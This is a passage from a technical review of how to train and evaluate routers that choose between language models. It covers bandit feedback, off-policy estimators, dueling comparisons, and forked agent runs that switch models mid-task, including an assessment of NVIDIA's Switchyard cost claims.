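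The basic method for evaluating a new model from an old model's log scores each list 1 if its first answer was the favourite and 0 if not. It then multiplies each score by the ratio of the new model's probability of producing that exact list to the old model's. These ratios can be extreme because there are so many possible lists.

Bhargava and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that a reader's favourite depends on which answers are shown, not their order. Suppose the old model listed answer A before answer B, and the reader preferred B. The basic method counts this as a failure. If the new model would put B first 60% of the time when it produces these two answers, the improved method gives a score of 0.6. It then weights the score by the ratio of the two models' chances of producing that pair in either order.

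The paper claims that the improved method is unbiased, but its formula for the 60% is not quite right. The formula divides the answer's probability by the total probability of the answers shown, which is generally exact only when the list contains every possible answer. For shorter lists, this differs from the figure given by the formula for producing a list, which assumes that each answer is drawn after the earlier ones are removed.

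In a test on 500 requests from Nectar, each with seven answers, the researchers treated Phi3 as the old model and evaluated mixtures of Phi3 and Llama 3. The improved method was the most accurate for lists of more than two answers, and the basic method was the least accurate at every length. The direct method did well for pairs because the first answer had close to a 50% chance of being the favourite on most requests, so a constant guess was good enough.

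An operator could apply this to a router that shows people answers from several models, but the definition of value is a poor fit. It measures whether the router ranks its own candidates correctly, not how good they are. To compare two routers, the operator would also need to know which router's answers people prefer.

### Training a router on one result per request

#### BaRP

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, built a router called BaRP that learns only from the chosen model's results. The P stands for preferences, but these are the operator's weights on quality and cost, not people's comparisons of answers. The reward for a choice is

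r = w_q · q − w_c · min(c/τ, 1),

where q is the answer's quality from 0 to 1, c is its cost, τ is a cap on cost, and the weights w_q and w_c add up to 1.

A small neural network reads the request's vector and the two weights and gives each model a probability. During training, the router draws a model from these probabilities, sees its result and adjusts the network to reduce

−(r − b) log π(a | x, w) − βH.

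π(a | x, w) is the probability the router assigned to the chosen model, a, and b is the average reward in the current batch of requests. With weights of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on cost, a perfect answer at half the cost cap gets a reward of 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. If the batch average is 0.40, that reward is above average, so the update makes the router more likely to choose the same model for similar requests. A failed answer at the same cost gets −0.15, which makes the router less likely to choose that model. H measures how evenly the probabilities are spread and discourages the router from settling on one model too early. Wei and colleagues vary the weights at random during training so that an operator can change them later without retraining.

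BaRP was trained on five tasks, four from RouterBench and one from Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. On new requests from those tasks, it averaged 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for GraphRouter, which learned from every model's results. On three tasks absent from training, BaRP scored 66.1% and the largest model 64.5%. Across all eight tasks, BaRP's choices cost $0.47 per thousand requests, compared with $3.29 for the largest model.

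Nearly all of BaRP's lead in accuracy comes from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two tasks from outside RouterBench. On the other six tasks, BaRP averages 79.5% and the largest model 79.6%, so the router's advantage there is its lower cost.

The test also makes learning easier than in a live service. RouterBench has every model's result, and Wei and colleagues simulate bandit feedback by hiding all but one. But they go through the training data 100 times and draw a model again each time, so the router can learn from several models' results on the same request, whereas a real log normally contains each request only once.

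With equal weights, BaRP scored 0.743, while three standard bandit methods scored 0.617 to 0.656. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to those methods' linear predictors. But BaRP still scored 0.740 when they gave it a linear final layer, so most of the gap probably has another cause.

#### OrcaRouter

The commercial router by Bao and colleagues can keep learning from its own choices with one of those standard methods, LinUCB. For a request with feature vector x, each model a gets the score

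xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x).

The first part is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for kinds of request that the model has rarely handled. After each answer, the router updates only the chosen model's numbers. It adds xxᵀ to the model's matrix Aₐ and the reward times x to a running total bₐ, then recalculates θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.

If there were only one kind of request, Aₐ would be the number of the model's past answers plus a starting value, say 1. With α at 1, a model with a total reward of 70 from 99 answers would have a predicted reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.10. A newer model with a total reward of 2 from 3 answers would have a predicted reward of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.50. The router would pick the newer model, because its prediction and bonus add up to 1.00 and the other model's add up to 0.80. The newer model's bonus would shrink as it gave more answers.

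Bao and colleagues trained four versions from scratch under simulated bandit feedback and tested them on RouterArena.

| How the router explores | RouterArena score |
|---|---|
| Best fixed model, no router | 70.31 |
| Uncertainty bonus only | 69.81 ± 0.40 |
| Random draws from plausible predictors | 70.00 ± 0.42 |
| Bonus plus occasional random choices | 70.71 ± 0.25 |
| Every model tried a set number of times, then bonus | 70.74 ± 0.08 |

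A router that learned from one result per request barely did as well as always using the best single model. The training set had only about 5,000 requests, so ten models would get about 500 results each, and each predictor has 424 weights to fit. The two versions that forced the router to try other models did best.

The version that scored 72.08 had the advantage of starting with predictors fitted to complete results, which Bao and colleagues got by running every model on a separate set of requests. They then continued training with bandit updates. They don't report a score from before those updates, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed. They also switched learning off during the test, so the score doesn't show whether the router would improve in use.

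#### What goes wrong without the other results

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that try to pick, from seven open models, the fastest one that answers correctly. It compared routers trained on every model's result for each request with the same routers trained on the result of one randomly chosen model per request. With one result per request, the routers' accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 points, but they became much worse at finding the fastest correct model. One simple neural router's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 83.6%, while the share of requests for which it picked the fastest correct model fell from 38.2% to 14.6%.

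If the training data records only that a slow model succeeded, a router can't learn whether a faster model would also have succeeded, so it favors the slow one. The clustering router Avengers sent every request to the largest model. BaRP came close, answering 88.6% correctly, compared with 89.1% for always using the largest model.

This failure may be avoidable. Because the logged models were chosen at random, the log contained enough information to estimate each model's accuracy and delay on common kinds of request, but the routers' training methods made poor use of it.

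More data of the same kind didn't help much either. In a second test, routers learned over five rounds, and the choices made in each round determined which results were available in the next. Two simple routers hardly improved, while BaRP's combined score for accuracy and speed rose from 0.294 to 0.320. When Li, Emelin and colleagues trained routers on logs from other routing policies, no router beat the combined score of the policy that produced its log.

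### Learning from live comparisons

A service can also show a user two answers and ask which is better. Learning to route from these votes while the service runs is a *dueling bandit* problem. It is hard to choose which two models to show, because comparing models whose quality is already well estimated adds little information, and showing two weak models will annoy the user.

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a method that keeps a range of plausible scoring rules, weighted by how well each explains past votes. For each request, it draws two rules at random and shows the user the model each one scores highest. Early on, the rules favour different models, so the user sees varied pairs. As votes accumulate, the drawn rules increasingly select the same good models. The method also gives some extra weight to optimistic rules, so it keeps trying models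 that might be better than those it has shown.

The votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the router learns only the differences between the models' values on a request. Chiang and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the value of the best model minus the average value of the two shown. If the best model has a value of 0.9 and the user sees it beside one with a value of 0.5, the regret is 0.2.

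Regret that averages over the two models in a duel understates what the duel costs. If the strong model costs 10 cents and the weak one 1 cent, showing both answers costs 11 cents, but the average is only 5.5. The average also leaves out the user's effort in reading two answers and the benefit of being able to use the better one. Duels cost least when both models are inexpensive, and an operator can limit them to a sample of requests.

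Chiang and colleagues found that the router's performance depends heavily on how the models are described. With standard text embeddings, regret kept growing at almost the same rate, so the router was hardly learning. Embeddings adjusted to reflect which categories each model is good at gave much lower regret on RouterBench, and also did better when requests from an unfamiliar benchmark appeared partway through.

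These tests used generated votes rather than votes from people. On RouterBench, Chiang and colleagues generated the votes from each model's average score on each benchmark. In the main test, they also included those averages in each model's description. The router therefore had less to learn than it would with real users, whose votes vary from one request to the next.

### Collecting the missing results

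An operator who can change the service has better options than analysing an old log. The table compares three.

| Remedy | What the operator gains | Main cost | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice on a small share of traffic | Users' real reactions to each model | Some users get a worse answer | Results of any model left out of the draw |
| A second model run on a sample, unseen by users | Two answers to the same request | Another call and a grader | How users would have reacted |
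| Human audit of a sample | A judgement of correctness or harm | Reviewers' time | Rare failures, unless the sample is well aimed |

Choosing models at random for some requests is often affordable. Suppose a service with 100,000 requests a day randomly assigns 2% of them between two models, so that each model gets about 1,000. If each model succeeds about 75% of the time, one day's data give an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. About half of the 2,000 requests go to the model the router would have rejected. If each of those requests loses 10 cents as a result, the experiment costs about $100 a day.

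Running a second model is better for comparing models on the same request, and it doesn't affect users. But the comparison depends on the grader, and running a second model may not be allowed on private data. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies how to choose requests for such checks under a fixed budget, and finds that choosing them carefully reduces regret.

Known sampling probabilities also help with audits. Suppose reviewers check all 500 requests that a safeguard flagged and a random 1% of the 99,500 it cleared. If they find 60 harmful requests among the flagged ones and 2 in the sample of cleared ones, the estimated total is 60 + 2/0.01 = 260. Finding one more or one fewer harmful request in that sample would change the estimate by 100.

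#### When random choice is unacceptable

Randomly switching off a filter for dangerous requests would cause harm and teach the operator little. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests in a million and its filter stops 95% of them, switching the filter off for a random 1% of traffic would let through nine or ten more harmful requests and give the operator only about ten cases to learn from.

The missing information is easier to get for filters, because several filters can check the same request without affecting the answer. The operator can record a new filter's decisions while the old one still controls what gets blocked. For blocked requests, the service can generate the answer without sending it, so reviewers can see whether it would have been harmful. An agent's proposed action has to be tested in a sealed environment, because carrying it out could itself cause harm.

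The operator can also randomise safely by only adding checks. A router like Mo and colleagues' could send its expert filters a random 2% of the conversations it would otherwise have cleared. Each violation they found would count as 50 in an estimate of how many the router misses. The extra checks would add some delay and a few false alarms. An agent can likewise ask for approval of a random sample of the actions it would otherwise have taken without asking, but it should not randomly skip approval for actions it would normally ask about.

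When choosing between models, the operator can draw only from those that meet a minimum standard on the request. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, learning users' preferences while keeping quality above a required level with high probability. This guarantee still allows an occasional bad answer, which may be tolerable when a user asks for a travel plan but not for instructions for a weapon.

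## How can a change of model in the middle of an agent's task be evaluated?

An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and a router can choose a different model for each call. A coding agent might use an expensive model to find a fault and a cheap one to edit the files and run the tests. An operator can't tell from the log of a single run whether such a switch is worthwhile, because the log doesn't include how the rest of the task would have gone with the other model.

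### Why looking up recorded answers fails

Replay evaluation works for single questions because the question stays the same whichever model answers it. With an agent, each action changes what the agent sees next. Suppose the recorded model opened a file of date functions at step 6, where a router would have switched models. If the new model opens the calendar file instead, it reads different text and does something different at step 7, and the log has no record of what would happen after that.

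Recording every way of assigning models to a task's steps isn't practical. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinRouterBench* that n models and m steps require nᵐ runs, which is more than a billion for two models and 30 steps.

Replay still works if the router picks one model for the whole task, because a table can store complete runs. It also works for a rule that abandons one model's attempt and restarts the task with another, because the second model doesn't build on the first one's work.

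### Forking a run

Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* measures what happens when the second model does inherit something. The agents repaired software faults from SWE-bench Verified by typing commands, with a limit of 50 steps. The two models were Qwen3 versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters, both compressed by storing their parameters less precisely.

1. One model attempts the task to the end.
2. At points 30% and 70% of the way through the recorded run, a fresh copy of the environment repeats every command up to that point.
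3. The other model receives the conversation so far and finishes the task.
4. As a control, the original model also finishes the task from the same point.

The control shows how much two runs differ when the model stays the same. When the environment was rebuilt, only one of 11,702 repeated commands gave a different return code. Gonuguntla ran six sets of 30 tasks, three switching to the larger model and three to the smaller one, for about 900 runs in all.

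In the table, a later state is "still valid" if the recorded run reached it before the two runs first differed.

| Switch | Point in the run | Later actions changed: switch | Later actions changed: control | Later states still valid: switch | Later states still valid: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 94% | 67% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
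| Large to small | 30% | 90% | 23% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% | 16% | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases. In the control, the first action differed in 35% of cases for the small model and 6% for the large one. Replay would therefore evaluate 92–97% of the decisions after an early switch in situations that never arose.

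These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the comparison counts two commands as different whenever their text differs, even if both print the same file. The controls don't fully correct for this, since a model is more likely to write a command the same way twice than to write it the way another model does.

Gonuguntla tested a replay rule for runs where the model changes mid-task. It predicts that each run will end as the new model's own recorded attempt at the task did. The rule was right in 97–100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. It was wrong in all five cases where it predicted success or the agent succeeded, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five. The repairs the rule predicted were also unlike the real ones, with similarity scores between 0 and 0.11 on a scale where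 identical text scores 1.

Switching changed whether a task succeeded in five runs, which involved three tasks. None of the 359 control runs changed a result.

The models solved only 0–3% of tasks alone, so the study's findings about success rest on very few successes. The study also covers only one family of models and one kind of task, and Gonuguntla calls it a pilot. The study shows that replay scores the wrong situations, but doesn't prove that replay would rank whole routers in the wrong order.

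#### Why the controls diverged too

About half of the large model's control runs and 90–96% of the small model's diverged from the original run, even though both models always picked the most probable next token, which should have made repeated runs identical.

The likely cause is rounding in the server's arithmetic. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference may change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token. The two models used different compression formats, so the experiment can't show whether the small model was less repeatable because of its format or because of the model itself.

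If a model solves a task 60% of the time, two independent runs of that model will have different outcomes about 48% of the time. An operator therefore can't learn much from repeating a task once with a different model. Forked runs need controls that continue with the original model, and preferably several runs of each kind.

### Why weighting a log works badly for long tasks

Inverse propensity scoring can correct a log of single answers, but for an agent it has to multiply together the corrections for every step. Suppose two models choose the same action 80% of the time at each step. They would agree throughout a five-step task in 33% of runs, but throughout a 50-step task in about one run in 70,000. An estimate for the longer task would depend on a few matching runs with very large weights.

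Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* that the weights grow exponentially with the length of the task. The direct method's bias also compounds when the two agents behave very differently, and the doubly robust estimator only partly solves these problems. Training has a similar difficulty. According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), small mismatches early in a run add up and change the later states, so correcting each action separately leaves an error.

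Liu, Xiong and colleagues instead train a simulator on recorded runs. After each action by the new agent, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, so the agent never acts in the real environment. They report that the simulator ranks agents accurately on several kinds of task, though errors can build up from one step to the next. A simulator trained on recorded runs may also simulate rare events poorly, such as a command that deletes the wrong database.

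If the operator randomised the choice of model, the weights depend on which models the router chose, not on the exact text they wrote. However, if the router picks between two models at random at each of 20 steps, each sequence of choices has about a one-in-a-million chance. It is much better to make one random choice per task, such as whether to switch after the tests first fail. Each option then has a 50% chance, and each result needs a weight of only two.

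### What a model loses by taking over

Continuing another model's work has drawbacks of its own. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured them on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested switches in both directions.

The researchers fixed seven switching points in advance, from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model usually took on tasks of similar difficulty. Depending on the test, the second model received the edited files alone, with the full record of the first model's work, or with a summary written by either model. Including the single-model baselines, there were 58,000 runs.

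The table averages the results over the seven switching points. It covers only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch to happen, so the single-model figures differ between the two directions.

| Arrangement | Claude: tasks solved | Claude: cost per task | GPT: tasks solved | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak to strong** | | | | |
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
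| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Strong takes over with full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong takes over with weak model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Strong takes over with files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong restarts from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| **Strong to weak** | | | | |
| Weak model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
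| Strong model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| Weak takes over with full record | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Weak takes over with files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

A strong model that took over with the full record recovered less than half of the quality gap (47% for Claude and 36% for GPT). With Claude, this also cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start. Opus read Haiku's long record at Opus's prices, which made each Opus step 2.2 times as expensive as with Haiku's summary.

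For Claude, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus was cheaper and more effective than continuing. For GPT, restarting cost 15 cents more per task than continuing but solved 16 more tasks per hundred, which is about 93 cents for each additional task solved.

The strong model did better when it received only the weak model's files and not the full record of its work. Its success rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points higher for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). The weak model did worse without the strong model's record, by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. The weak model's reasoning seems to mislead the strong model, even though the strong model's reasoning helps the weak one. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work only raised its success rate from 69.3% to 70.5%.

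*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found records more consistently useful. The researchers interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 tasks, froze the files, and had three models continue from each point with different amounts of information. Records or notes cut the median number of actions and tool responses by 20–59% and raised the success rate by 1–15 percentage points. The models were broadly similar in size, so the study did not test a weak model handing over to a much stronger one. In both studies, a model with no record had to do more work to find out what had already happened.

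The timing of the switch also matters. With the full record, Opus recovered 57% of the quality gap when it took over early and 39% when it took over late, while Sol recovered 44% and 30%. Haiku, however, recovered more of the gap when it took over from Opus late (61%) than early (35%). Timing made little difference for Luna.

The better direction to switch also depends on the task. Ganz and colleagues tested Claude in conversations where the user revealed the requirements a few at a time. Switching from the weak model to the strong one recovered 86% of the performance gap between them, compared with 31% for the reverse switch, because only the last model saw the whole request.

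These results suggest that replay can rank switching rules in the wrong order. The rule in *The Replay Gap* predicts that a task will end as it did when the second model worked alone. For the GPT pair, it would predict success rates of 83.7% for switching up and 63.6% for switching down. The actual rates with the full record were 67.5% and 81.0%. The two directions cover somewhat different tasks, but the strong model alone did about equally well on both sets, so the difference in tasks can't account for the reversal.

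Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per arrangement and switched models at fixed points, whether or not the agent was struggling. A router that switches only when it detects signs of trouble would do so on a different set of tasks and might get different results.

### NVIDIA's claim for Switchyard

In August 2026, NVIDIA released NeMo Switchyard, a free routing library that can choose a model for each step of an agent's work. NVIDIA describes two ways of switching during a task. An *escalation router* starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one when a judging model detects repeated errors or loops. A *stage router* uses the strong model for exploration and serious errors, and the cheap one for routine edits.

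NVIDIA claims that Switchyard kept "frontier-level accuracy" while cutting the cost of completing tasks to nearly a third of the cost with Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The figure comes from NVIDIA's internal benchmarks, as Shivam also points out in *AI agents are changing how companies choose*. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error.

In *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*, Patience (2026) reads NVIDIA's chart as showing that adding one small model to Opus cut the cost from about $180 to $95, and that adding two more cut it to $72, or 40% of the original. The share of tasks completed hardly changed. Patience objects that no team concerned about cost would use Opus for every step, so comparing the router with Opus alone overstates its savings.

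NVIDIA reports two partners' tests in more detail, and both show some loss of accuracy. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran 145 tasks five times with the escalation router. Costs fell by 74% and accuracy by about 6 points. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, saved about 28% with staged routing and scored 2.8 points below Opus 5.

A large saving without much loss is plausible, though. Yang and colleagues tested routers by running 100 coding tasks live.

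| Choice of model at each step | Tasks solved (of 100) | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 every time | 74 | $54.73 |
| Trained router | 75 | $25.66 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 75 | $55.61 |
| Router with hand-written rules | 73 | $172.56 |

Yang and colleagues trained a router by taking successful runs by strong models, replacing one step at a time with a cheaper model, and running each task to the end to see whether it still passed. In a live test, this router cut costs by 53%, while hand-written rules cost three times as much as not routing. A nearest-neighbour router saved 56% in their offline test but nothing in the live one. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, because the two tests used different ones and the offline test included questions the router had already seen. The 100 live tasks came from only two software projects.

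Switchyard's routers can switch models in both the direction that Ganz and colleagues found favourable and the one they found unfavourable. Ganz and colleagues' results show that an operator can't predict the effect of a switch from how each model performs alone. They don't refute NVIDIA's claim, because the models, prices and reasons for switching all differ.

To check the claim, someone independent of NVIDIA should take tasks that played no part in tuning the router and randomly assign each one to an arrangement. The arrangements should include:

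- Opus 4.8 at every step
- the cheap model at every step
- Switchyard
- a router that picks one model for the whole task
- random switching that uses Opus as often as Switchyard does.

The last comparison would show whether Switchyard's choice of when to change models matters. KDnuggets' *Switchyard* describes a built-in random route that could provide this comparison by sending a set share of requests to the strong model. Fresh tasks matter because the recommended threshold for the stage router comes from one coding benchmark, according to Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new LLM routing infrastructure NeMo Switchyard*.

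Evaluators should decide beforehand how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, and count every cost, including the judging model, lost reuse of cached text and repeated attempts. If both arrangements solve about 75% of tasks, measuring the difference to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,600 tasks for each. Opus 4.7 cost Ganz and colleagues 72 cents per task, so 1,600 Opus runs would cost about $1,150. Giving every arrangement the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

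### Choosing a test, and actions that cannot be undone

| Method | Cost | What it measures well | Main weakness | Risk from irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Almost nothing once the runs exist | One model for a whole task; restarts | Wrong situations after a switch | None, because nothing runs |
| Learned simulator | Training, then model calls | Many new agents, before any real test | Errors build up; rare events may be missing | None |
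| Forked runs | The rest of the task for each fork | The effect of a switch at a known point | The operator must be able to rebuild the environment | None if all outside services are fake |
| Live trial | Whole tasks, plus the cost of failures | The complete router in real use | Slow, and needs many tasks | Real harm, unless the trial runs in a sealed copy |

Forking a run at 30% and 70%, with a control each time, costs about as much as two extra runs. Forking a 30-step run after every step but the last would add 435 steps, or more than 14 extra runs, for each alternative model. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) does measure the effect of an intervention at every step, not only those a trigger would select. This can reveal steps where the agent needed help but the trigger would not have fired. An operator with less money could fork at a few random steps.

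Forked runs are safe for code because a container, a sealed copy of a computer system, can start fresh each time. They are unsafe for an agent that sends emails or money, because recreating the situation means sending the earlier emails and payments again. For such an agent, the operator has to replace the bank and the mail server with fakes that only record each request.

Switching models mid-task can cause an action to happen twice. According to *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), a model that takes over may repeat an operation even when the handoff message correctly records it as complete. If the message wrongly records it as complete, the model may skip the operation. A test should therefore count the actions the agents actually carried out and also check the final answer. In live use, for example, attaching a unique number to each payment lets the bank reject a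 duplicate.

An operator can also have a second model propose the next action while the first stays in control. This is safe and uses real situations, but it tests one action at a time and can't show where the second model's choices would have led.

Bhatti and Vaddina's upper limit on what routing could gain on AgentDojo applies only to routers that choose a model before the agent starts. A router that can switch models after the agent has read a planted instruction might do better. Measuring whether it does would require forked or live runs with fake passwords and fake money.
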